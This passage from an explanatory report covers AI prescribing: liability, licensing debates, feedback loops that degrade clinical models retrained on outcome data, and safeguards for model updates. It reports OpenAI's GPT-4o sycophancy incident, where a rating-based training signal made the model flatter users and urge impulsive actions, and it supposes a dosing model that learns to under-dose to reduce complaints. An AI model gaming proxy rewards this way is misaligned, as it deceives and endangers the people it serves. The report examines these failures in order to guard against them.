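A clinician's approval of messages helps the developer most. In American cases about drugs and devices, courts often accept that a maker has met its duty to warn patients if it properly warned their doctor. This defence makes little sense when the message bypasses the doctor. FDA clearance wouldn't protect the developer much. UpDoc used a route that compares a device with one already on sale, and the Supreme Court has held that this route generally doesn't block state claims against a device maker,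 though the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many of them.

Developers can try to protect themselves by contract. The law professor Michelle Mello says Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Courts may not enforce such a clause. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a hospital's release from negligence claims, partly because a patient who needs treatment can't bargain over the terms. Courts in other states vary in whether they enforce these clauses, and a clause can discourage claims even if a court would reject it.

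Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its system. Liability insurance normally pays when the insured party is legally responsible, so if a company successfully disclaims responsibility, the patient may have nothing to collect. Saag, in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, a physician's blog, therefore goes too far in concluding from the insurance that Doctronic assumes the liability a doctor usually carries. Utah could remove this risk to patients by requiring every company in its pilots to drop the disclaimer as a condition of the waiver.

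Marcus would also need evidence of which readings the software used, which version was running and whether his doctor changed anything, and the companies he might sue hold all of it. Public Citizen (2026), in a letter supporting the Utah medical board, warned that patients face substantial barriers to getting such records, and asked for logs that show what the software recommended and how a clinician responded. Without such logs, the doctor and the developer can each blame the other.

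Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This position benefits providers, but it is right about Marcus's 28 units, since no clinic could have found the fault in the code. It is less convincing for errors that the doctor or clinic could have prevented more easily than the developer, such as setting Marcus's maximum dose at 80 units instead of 40 or keeping an old phone number. Responsibility should depend on the ability to prevent the error, and a doctor with two minutes per message has less of that ability than people might assume from her signature.

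Clinics can settle some liability questions in advance. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* advises them to check their malpractice cover and their contracts with developers. The companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but that agreement can't remove the claim of a patient who didn't sign it.

The European Union is making such claims easier with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly includes software and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove negligence. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

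### Arguments over prescribing authority

Supporters of AI prescribing think the law should let a system hold prescribing authority itself. Their best argument is access, because a person without a doctor has nobody to approve a message. Requiring approval leaves her without treatment rather than making her treatment safer. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that automating routine tasks could let doctors manage thousands more patients. The Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank whose template many of the state licensing bills follow, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Some doctors surely worry about their income, but that doesn't answer the point about blood thinners and stomach ulcers made by Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board but was speaking only for himself.

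Bressman makes a more careful case for licensing AI, but criticises Utah's version. A language model can interpret tests, adjust doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a clinician than a glucose meter. A licence would combine an entry standard with continued checks. Passing a medical examination would not be enough, because models that do well on test questions can still invent facts, tell patients what they want to hear or vary unpredictably. Bressman also wants one national authority to set the standard, so companies can't choose their own benchmarks state by state.

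Public Citizen objects that no software has a medical licence or a professional's ethical duties, and wants every prescription to remain attributable to a clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the case. A legislature could impose equivalent duties on the company behind the software, so the point about ethics isn't decisive. Accountability is the harder problem. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose her livelihood, which gives her a reason to be careful. When software prescribes carelessly, the penalty has to fall on a company, which may have few assets or may close.

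One doctor's misunderstanding about insulin affects her own patients, while an AI system licensed to prescribe would repeat its mistake with everyone who uses it. But a regulator could stop that mistake everywhere at once by suspending the system, which no medical board can do for a bad habit shared by thousands of doctors. A licence would also have to specify which version of the system it covers, because an update could change how the system prescribes.

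Software mostly doesn't need prescribing authority to titrate a drug. A doctor can authorise a range of doses in advance, and the software can then tell the patient to take 20 units tonight, for example, without asking the doctor to approve that dose and without becoming a prescriber. The doctor remains responsible for the plan, and the developer is responsible for making sure the software follows it correctly. There is a stronger case for giving software its own authority when patients have no doctor to write such a plan. These patients are also the least likely to have someone who notices a mistake, so a state that grants the authority should first require the company to accept liability for its prescriptions, carry enough insurance to pay claims and give patients the full record when something goes wrong.

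## How outcome data can mislead a retrained model

A company that runs treatment software collects records of what the software recommended and what happened to each patient afterwards. It can use these records to retrain the model. Doctronic, for example, plans to train its system on clinical outcomes. The simplest method is to count good outcomes as evidence of good advice and bad outcomes as evidence of bad advice, but this can make the model worse even if the records are accurate.

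### Why an outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right

Outcome data can mislead a retrained model when a patient doesn't follow the recommended treatment. Suppose the software tells Joan to take 10 mg of amlodipine, but she goes back to 5 mg after a week. Her blood pressure a month later is then poor evidence about the higher dose. Other treatments can also mislead the model. If Marcus finishes a course of steroid tablets in the week after the software raises his insulin dose, a fall in his fasting glucose that week may have little to do with the insulin, because steroids raise blood glucose.

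Outcome data can also mislead a model when patients leave the service, especially if they leave because the treatment harmed them. Suppose 100 patients increase their insulin quickly and ten have a severe episode of low blood sugar. Eight of those ten delete the app. The company's data now include two severe episodes among 92 patients, or about 2%, when the true rate was 10%. A model retrained on these data would recommend fast increases too readily.

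Doctors also tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who do worse on average whatever they take. An effective treatment can then look harmful. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome. In this invented example, a second blood pressure drug halves every patient's risk of going into hospital:

| Patients | Admitted with a second drug | Admitted with one drug |
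|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild disease | 2 of 100 (2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| All | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

A model trained only on the bottom row would recommend against the second drug. Comparing patients whose disease is similarly severe corrects the mistake, but only if the records include each patient's severity.

Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites a model that rated people with pneumonia as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated those patients more intensively. A service that used the model to decide who could stay at home might have denied that care to the people who most needed it.

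### How a model can unlearn a useful warning

A model's success can mislead it in the same way when it is retrained. Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 patients would deteriorate in the next month without extra treatment. The model flags 320 patients, including 160 of those 200, and the service treats everyone it flags. Treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 160, so 80 flagged patients still deteriorate, along with the 40 the model missed. The total falls from 200 to 120.

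The developer then retrains the model on these results. Only 80 of the 320 flagged patients deteriorated, so the risk for patients like them now appears to be 25% instead of 50%. The service treats patients only if their risk is above 30%, so the new version doesn't flag them. If a similar group of patients joins the service each month and the developer always retrains on the latest month, the results alternate:

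| Model version | Estimated risk for the 320 patients | Does the service treat them? | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | Yes | 120 |
| Retrained once | 25% | No | 200 |
| Retrained twice | 50% | Yes | 120 |

Keeping the old data only delays the problem. If the developer adds each new month's data to one month of data from before the model was in use, the estimated risk falls to 37.5%, then 33%, and drops below 30% after five months.

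The 25% figure is correct as the risk *with* treatment, but the service mistakenly uses it to decide who needs treatment. That decision depends on the risk *without* treatment and on how much treatment helps. A more capable model trained on the same data would make the same mistake, though perhaps with a more precise estimate of the risk with treatment.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

Adam and colleagues simulated this problem using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted a death and doctors believed it, the patient received palliative care and died. The hospital's records would then show that the prediction was right.

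The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who would have survived. When doctors always trusted the model, this rate kept rising as the researchers updated it, but the model's AUC barely changed. AUC is a common measure of accuracy. Here, it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

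A model with regular updates did better than one without updates when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis, and the rise was much slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) assumed, more hopefully, that acting on a prediction sometimes saves the patient. They simulated this by changing some recorded deaths to survivals ("label inversions"). In their mildest scenario, acting on the model's correct warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths it predicted. After one round of retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms would therefore rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors.

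That drop is surprisingly large for such a small effect, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly considered safe would die of neglect because staff relied on the prediction. If 10% of patients die, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 admissions, nearly as many as the warnings prevent. The extra deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must still identify 90% of deaths has to flag many more people. The researchers report that retraining made the model worse even with little or no neglect, so the finding that retraining does harm is more reliable than the size of the drop.

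They also found that one model can distort the data for another. Warnings from a kidney injury model prevented some later deaths, which changed the data for a new model that predicted death. When the warnings prevented half of the linked outcomes they could affect, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Similarly, a service that titrates Joan's blood pressure drugs could distort the data for another company's stroke model, and that company might not know the service existed.

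Regular retraining can still help when the model hasn't influenced the outcomes, so avoiding it altogether isn't a safe general rule. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Without retraining, the model got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022.

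### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if making it changes what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two examples from hospitals. A warning that a patient is likely to be readmitted can prompt extra care that keeps her at home. A prediction that a patient will probably die can come true because it leads doctors to withdraw treatment.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining then follows this formula:

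θₜ₊₁ = arg min_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the current model, z is a patient's data and outcome, and ℓ is the size of the model's error. The next model is the one with the smallest average error on the data the current model helped produce. In ordinary machine learning, D doesn't depend on θ.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on data collected while it is in use produces the same model. The service with 320 flagged patients has no stable model, because these patients look low-risk when treated and high-risk when untreated. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that retraining reaches a stable model require that a slight change in the model changes the data only slightly. A strict treatment threshold breaks this condition, because all 320 patients lose their treatment when their estimated risk moves from 31% to 29%.

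A stable model could still be bad for patients, because the formula minimises prediction error and a model can predict deaths very accurately if its predictions cause them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a related risk. In its simulations, models became much more accurate when they could take their own predictions into account, but changing the decision rule then made the same model steer outcomes towards a chosen result, so someone still has to decide which result is worth pursuing.

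A model retrained on a company's existing patients may also predict poorly for new ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model can generalise when people react to it. In their worst case, the model's predictions come true among the people in the data but fail in the wider population. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A treatment service faces this trade-off because the more patients it treats successfully, the less it learns about what would have happened without treatment.

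### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its accuracy improves. Their example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people at the end of life. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

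In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 100 of the 200 patients die and the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital starts using the model, 120 die and the AUC rises to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

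In the example with 320 flagged patients, the AUC instead falls from 0.80 to 0.70 as the number of events falls from 200 to 120. A company that judged both models by their AUC would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the useful one.

Calibration is no better as a test. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% risk have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it did not change treatment in a way that affected outcomes. If half of the 320 flagged patients still deteriorated after treatment, as predicted, the model would be perfectly calibrated even though the treatment had not helped.

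These results apply when doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Dose titration is more complicated, so the exact rules may not carry over. But the examples still show that stable accuracy after deployment can't establish that a model is safe.

Retraining can then make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model estimates a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then estimates that similar patients have no chance. ECMO may improve in the meantime, but the hospital's data can't show whether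 it would now save them.

A follow-up service could do the same with attention instead of a machine. If its model predicts that Marcus won't answer messages, the service might send him fewer and save its nurses' calls for other patients. That would make him more likely to drop out, and if he did, the prediction would look correct.

### Proxy outcomes

Strokes and kidney failure take years to appear, so companies may instead train their models on *proxy outcomes*, which are results they can measure sooner. These can improve even when patients' health does not.

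Satisfaction is the easiest proxy to collect. If Marcus asks whether he can stop finger-prick tests, he may give a better rating to a message saying he can than to one explaining why he needs them. Adherence measures whether patients follow instructions, so if a fault changes his insulin instruction from 20 units to 28 and he injects 28, he counts as a success. Refills show that a patient collected her tablets but not how much she took. Joan could collect 10 mg tablets every month and cut them in half. A model that learned to maximise refills would also tend to renew drugs that patients should stop.

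Training on clinician agreement can also mislead a model, because clinicians miss errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI system that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. Its advice was actively harmful in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 59% of those. A developer that treated accepted advice as good would therefore have mislabelled harmful advice in about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, so a developer that labelled advice as good whenever the patient had a good outcome would have made the same mistake.

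Blood pressure and blood sugar are better proxies because they are closer to the outcomes that matter, but a model can still exploit a badly chosen summary of them. Marcus's average of 95 on day 19 was within his target range even though it included a reading of 64.

A well-documented failure of a proxy occurred outside medicine. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model overly agreeable, so that it endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the behaviour in check, so the ratings were probably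 only part of the cause.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

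OpenAI could see flattery in its model's text, but a treatment service might not be able to spot a harmful pattern by reading messages. If a model learned to recommend slightly low doses because patients complain less about side effects, each message would look reasonable, and the extra strokes might not appear for years. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Even long-term satisfaction would be a poor substitute for health in a treatment service. Patient ratings are still useful for finding confusing messages, but they shouldn't influence the dose.

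### Recording each step separately

The cheapest remedy is to keep better records. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate the use of a model, its recommendation, the clinician's decision, the treatment the patient receives and the outcome. For Joan, and assuming her doctor reviewed the message, the record would look like this:

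| Step | Joan's record | What the service could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Take 10 mg | It couldn't tell which advice to evaluate |
| Use | Her doctor read it before deciding | It might credit the model with a decision the doctor made alone |
| Decision | Her doctor approved 10 mg | It might blame Joan for a dose her doctor had changed |
| Treatment taken | 10 mg for a week, then 5 mg | It would attribute her result to 10 mg |
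| Outcome | 138/86 after four weeks | It might assume she had reached her target |

Yang and colleagues warn that a match between the recommendation and the treatment doesn't prove that the model influenced the doctor, who might have chosen 10 mg anyway. An overall adherence rate isn't enough either. If doctors reject 20% of recommendations, they might be correcting the model's errors for the sickest patients or overlooking good advice for them, and the effects on patients would be very different.

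The framework is for models that advise clinicians. When software messages a patient autonomously, the patient decides whether to follow the advice, so the service should record her decision and her reason. A reason such as "I stopped because my ankles swelled" would be more useful for training the next model than another blood pressure reading.

Such records also let developers identify patients whose care a model has changed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking these patients. Developers can then leave them out of the training data. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. But a treatment model trained without flagged patients learns least about the people at highest risk. In Vaid and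 colleagues' simulations, neither dropping patients nor marking them in the data fully restored the model's performance.

### Adjusting for the effect of treatment

A better approach is to estimate each patient's outcome under each possible treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call *prediction under intervention*. For the 320 flagged patients, such a model would estimate a 50% risk without treatment and 25% with it, so the service would keep treating them. *AI as an intervention* likewise argues that recommending treatment is a causal task and needs causal methods.

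Trying to achieve this by adding treatment to the model as another input can backfire, as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains. Sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, so a model may take treatment itself as a sign of high risk, just as the second blood pressure drug seemed to increase admissions.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the effect of treatment separately and use it to work out how many events would have happened without the model. In the example, total events fell from 20% of patients to 12%, a change of −8 percentage points. The model flagged 32% of patients, and 25% of those deteriorated. The corrected risk among flagged patients is:

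0.25 − (−0.08 / 0.32) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 50%

Without a correction, a working model can appear to perform very badly. In one of Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points after deployment. Although the model had not changed, its apparent sensitivity (the share of events it predicted) was then off by about 40%, and the share of its warnings that appeared correct was off by about 65%.

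The correction needs a good estimate of the treatment effect, though not always a perfect one. In the example, the corrected risk stays above the 30% threshold as long as the developer estimates that treatment prevents more than a sixth of events. Treatment actually prevents half of them, so the estimate can be much too low and the correction will still work. But confounding by indication could make the treatment look useless or harmful, and the correction would then fail completely. Like off-policy evaluation, the correction also assumes that the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. For common drugs, an estimate from a randomised trial is usually safer.

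The method has so far worked only in simulation, and it handles only one prediction per patient and a yes-or-no outcome. It would need considerable work before it could handle a case like that of Marcus, whose dose may change every three days.

### Randomising within safe limits

Random assignment removes confounding because chance, not the patient's condition, decides who gets which treatment. A service can limit randomisation to options that seem equally good. If Joan's doctor would be equally happy to add a second drug now or wait four weeks, the software could choose at random and record the probability it used. A clinician should approve both options in advance, and the software should leave out anyone with a reason to prefer one of them. For Marcus, the service could compare dose reviews every three days with reviews every four, but it shouldn't randomise the response to a reading of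 64.

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is. A trial needs about 58 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 25% risk and a 50% risk. It needs about 2,300 in each group to detect a difference between a 1% and a 2% risk of severe low blood sugar. Randomisation can therefore quickly show whether a treatment lowers blood pressure, but a small service may never have enough patients to learn which option causes fewer rare injuries.

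Adam and colleagues object that doctors would lose trust in a model that gave different advice for two similar patients, and conclude that hospitals wouldn't accept it. This concern is serious if doctors don't know the advice is randomised, but weaker if they know that the evidence doesn't favour either option, since they often make different choices for similar patients themselves.

Services can also randomise whole clinics or teams in a *cluster-randomised trial*. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to find out whether using a model helps patients, because it compares health outcomes instead of predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. These drawbacks make a trial impractical for every small update, but they don't justify never running one.

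### Held-out groups and their ethical limits

A developer can also keep a random group of patients outside the model's influence. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes calculating no risk scores for these patients, so that their outcomes show what happens without the model. However, these patients lose any benefit the model would have brought.

In the earlier example, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients would include about 32 whom the model would have flagged. Sixteen of them would deteriorate, and treatment would have prevented eight of those events. The developer would learn that the risk without treatment is about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 66%. Because this is clearly above the 30% threshold, the next version would keep flagging these patients. Retraining without a held-out group would lead to 80 preventable events in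 the next month alone, compared with eight from holding patients out.

In a held-out group half that size, only four preventable events would occur, but the interval would run from 28% to 72%, and the developer couldn't be sure that the risk was above the threshold. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) offers methods for choosing the size and advises developers to plan their updates before they deploy a model. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models in clinical use often lacked an updating strategy.

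The ethical question remains open despite the net benefit, because the eight people who deteriorate are not the ones who benefit from the better model. Choosing a new group at random for each update spreads the burden but doesn't remove it. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding a model's output becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on it as part of standard care.

Holding patients out is most defensible when nobody yet knows whether the model helps and the held-out patients still get good ordinary care. For Marcus, good ordinary care could mean a nurse adjusting his insulin by the usual rule, but not leaving his dose alone for six months to see what happens. Once good evidence shows that flagged patients benefit from treatment, a service shouldn't withhold it to get cleaner data. It can still compare two versions of the software, as long as both lead to treatment for the patients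 known to need it.

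## Controlling model updates based on patient outcomes

Suppose the company behind Joan's blood pressure software wants to replace version 3 of its model with version 4. It plans to retrain the model on a year of follow-up records from 10,000 patients, hoping that the new version will be better at judging who needs a second drug. Outcome records can make a model worse even when they are accurate, so the company needs several points at which somebody can stop the update:

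| Gate | Who decides | What would stop version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Privacy officer, and an ethics board if the work is research | Patients gave their data for another purpose |
| Data quality | Data manager and a clinician | Too many records lack the dose the patient took |
| Retraining | An engineer from another team | Nobody can reproduce the new model from the saved data and code |
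| Comparison | Clinical safety lead | It does worse than version 3 in an important group of patients |
| Silent running | Clinical safety lead and a pharmacist | It makes dangerous recommendations on live data |
| Limited release | The health service's medical director | Serious harms exceed a limit set in advance |
| Full release | Medical director; staff on duty can pause it | Its recommendations or patients' outcomes change unexpectedly |

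No law requires this exact sequence, and a small company might combine some of the roles. But the person who can stop an update shouldn't be the one who promised customers a release date. The company should also put the limits in writing before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months on an update is likely to excuse a narrow failure.

### Permission to use patients' records

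In the United States, the rules depend largely on whether retraining is quality improvement or research. HIPAA lets Joan's clinic use her record without her permission to improve its own care, if the main purpose isn't to produce generalisable knowledge. Research on her identifiable record normally requires her written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The Common Rule, which covers most federally funded research on people, defines research similarly. The FDA has separate rules for studies that test a device on patients.

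A clinic that retrains a model to send its own patients fewer wrong messages has a good case for calling this quality improvement. A software company has a weaker case if it wants to use the clinic's records to improve a product it sells to other clinics. The company handles the records on the clinic's behalf, so it may use them only as HIPAA and its contract allow. Health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover may be bound mainly by their own privacy promises and by consumer protection law.

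Companies can avoid many of these limits by *de-identifying* the records, which takes them outside HIPAA. They can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. For titration, the order of events matters more than the calendar date, so a developer can replace Marcus's dates with day 1, day 4 and day 7. Free text is harder to clean, since a patient may mention her daughter's name or an accident that was in the local paper. De-identification also makes later corrections difficult. If Joan tells her clinic that she never stayed on 10 mg, the company may no longer be able to find her record to correct the dose.

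European law treats health data as a special category, so a company needs both a general legal basis for using the data and a further ground specific to health data, such as explicit consent, the provision of care, public health or scientific research. Some of these grounds depend on national law, so Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, recommend recording the ground separately for each source of data. The new European Health Data Space will also let developers apply for permits to analyse records from several institutions inside a secure system, although this part of the law is still being phased in. However, Khan and Saeed point out that a company could obtain and process data lawfully and still break the AI Act if the data don't represent the patients who will use the product.

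### What withdrawal can undo

Suppose Joan agreed to let the company train on her data and changes her mind after version 4 is in use. In Europe, withdrawing consent stops further use that relies on it, but doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. She can ask the company to erase her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping the data. In the United States, she can revoke a HIPAA authorisation, except where the organisation has already acted on it.

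Deleting a patient's record doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Her data slightly changed parameters that other patients' data also changed, so her influence can't be isolated and deleted. The only certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without her data. Researchers are developing faster methods, called *machine unlearning*, but it is difficult to prove that these methods remove all of her influence. A practical policy is to stop using her data immediately and exclude it from training the next version. The consent form should explain this, because "you can withdraw at any time" suggests more than the company can deliver.

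The privacy risk depends on the model. A model that estimates blood pressure from a few numbers reveals almost nothing about Joan, but a language model trained on her messages might repeat parts of them. If the update doesn't need her messages, the company should leave them out.

In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. A company that trains a model before checking that it has permission to use the data therefore risks being ordered to delete the model.

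### Checking the data and retraining

At the next gate, a clinician decides whether to approve the patient records for training. Suppose 2,400 of the 10,000 patients never confirmed which dose they took. If the company left them out and they had gone to hospital twice as often as the others, a model trained on the remaining 7,600 would make treatment look safer than it is. The clinician should therefore see the excluded patients' outcomes before approving the data.

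The company then divides the records into a training set and a test set. It should keep each patient's records in the same set, because a patient like Joan has a record for every month. If ten of her records were in the training set and two in the test set, the model could do well on those two by learning her usual pattern, which wouldn't help with a new patient.

Trying many versions can also make the winner look better than it is. Suppose engineers train 20 candidates that each give a wrong recommendation in 5% of cases, and test them all on the same 1,000 cases. If the candidates' mistakes were unrelated, the best one would appear to have an error rate of about 3.7% just by luck. Real candidates share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the winner on one set of cases and testing it on a separate set that they don't use until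 the final test.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

Versions 3 and 4 should both be tested on a fixed set of older cases and a set of recent ones. The older cases show whether the new version has lost an ability that earlier versions had. The recent cases show whether it works for current patients, who may be older or take newer drugs than those in the older cases. The fixed set needs maintenance, since a recommendation that was right in 2024 may be wrong under a later guideline.

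The outcome alone can't show what the right treatment advice was for either set. Clinicians should judge the recommendations without knowing which version produced them, and the company should use results from randomised comparisons where it has them.

An improvement in the overall result can hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose the versions gave these numbers of dangerous recommendations:

| Patients | Version 3 | Version 4 |
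|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or under | 92 of 4,600 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,600 (1.3%) |
| Over 80 | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| All | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |

If version 4 is safer overall but raises doses too quickly in people over 80, who are more likely to be injured if they faint, the safety lead should stop the update or keep version 3 for this group while engineers look for the cause. The company should list the groups that matter before the test, because if it checks 20 groups, one may look worse by chance. Some groups will be too small to test reliably. If version 4 makes no dangerous recommendations for 40 patients with a rare condition, the true rate could still be about 7%, so a clinician should continue to review messages to these patients.

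Comparing each version only with the one before it can allow a slow decline in safety. Suppose the company accepts any version whose rate of dangerous recommendations is at most half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's. After five updates, the rate could have risen from 2% to 4.5% even though every version passed its comparison. The company should also compare every new version with the original.

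### Silent running and limited release

In shadow mode, the new version makes recommendations from live data, but the current version still sends the messages. Suppose the service produces 10,000 recommendations in four weeks and the versions disagree on 400. At five minutes each, a pharmacist would need about 33 hours to review the disagreements, far less than reviewing everything. She should also check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree, since both could be wrong.

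This stage can reveal faults that never appeared in the test files. Suppose the pharmacist judges 30 of version 3's recommendations dangerous and only 12 of version 4's, but nine of those 12 involve patients from one laboratory. The laboratory sends kidney results in a format that version 4 can't read, and testing missed the problem because engineers had tidied the old files first. The update should wait until engineers have fixed this, even though version 4 made fewer dangerous recommendations overall.

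Silent running can't show how patients react, because none of them receives version 4's advice. The service needs a limited release to find out. It could randomly assign 500 patients to version 4 for four weeks and compare them with patients who stay on version 3. Without the comparison group, a heatwave that lowered everyone's blood pressure could look like an effect of the update. Each patient should stay on one version, so that Joan doesn't get contradictory advice from week to week.

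If none of the 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 events per 10,000 patients. A second stage with 2,000 patients and no events would lower that limit to about 0.15%, or 15 per 10,000. Releasing an update in stages can't rule out every rare harm, but it avoids exposing all patients to the update at once.

A limited release may need ethical review. In an FDA webinar, an ethics board member asked whether studies under an authorised update plan would need the agency's permission as device investigations. An FDA official replied that it would depend on the device, but that most would probably not pose a significant risk, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). That may be true of software that reads images, but a study that changes insulin doses is harder to describe as low-risk.

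### Monitoring and rollback

After full release, problems are likely to appear in the software's behaviour before they appear in patients' outcomes. One warning sign would be version 4 recommending a dose increase in 20% of cases in its second week, up from 12% during testing. Staff should also watch for more reports of dizziness, fewer escalations and missing readings. Hospital admissions are more important but take longer to appear, and some are never reported to the company.

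Any staff member on duty should be able to pause version 4, since a mistaken pause would only delay a few messages. Only the medical director should be able to restart it, because doing so by mistake could repeat the harm.

OpenAI's rollback of its GPT-4o update took about 24 hours, and in that time an insulin service could send every patient another dosing message. The company running such a service should therefore rehearse a rollback before releasing an update, and check that the previous version can still read data saved by the new one.

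If version 4 of the model wrongly raised 900 doses in six weeks, restoring version 3 would leave those doses in place, and version 3 would use them as its starting point. The service needs a list of the 900 patients, and clinicians need time to decide what each should take. Some patients shouldn't return to the old dose at once, because suddenly reducing certain blood pressure drugs can be dangerous.

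### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

If version 3 is an authorised medical device in the United States, the company may also need the FDA's approval for version 4. A significant change normally requires a new application, but since 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The company describes these changes in a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which the agency reviews together with the device. Plans are optional, and adding one to a device already on sale usually requires a new application.

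FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three components as the version of December 2024, which FDA staff explained in the webinar:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists a small number of specific changes. It also states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every site will get the same version.
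- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company explains how it will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the unmodified device and explains how the protocol will limit the risks.

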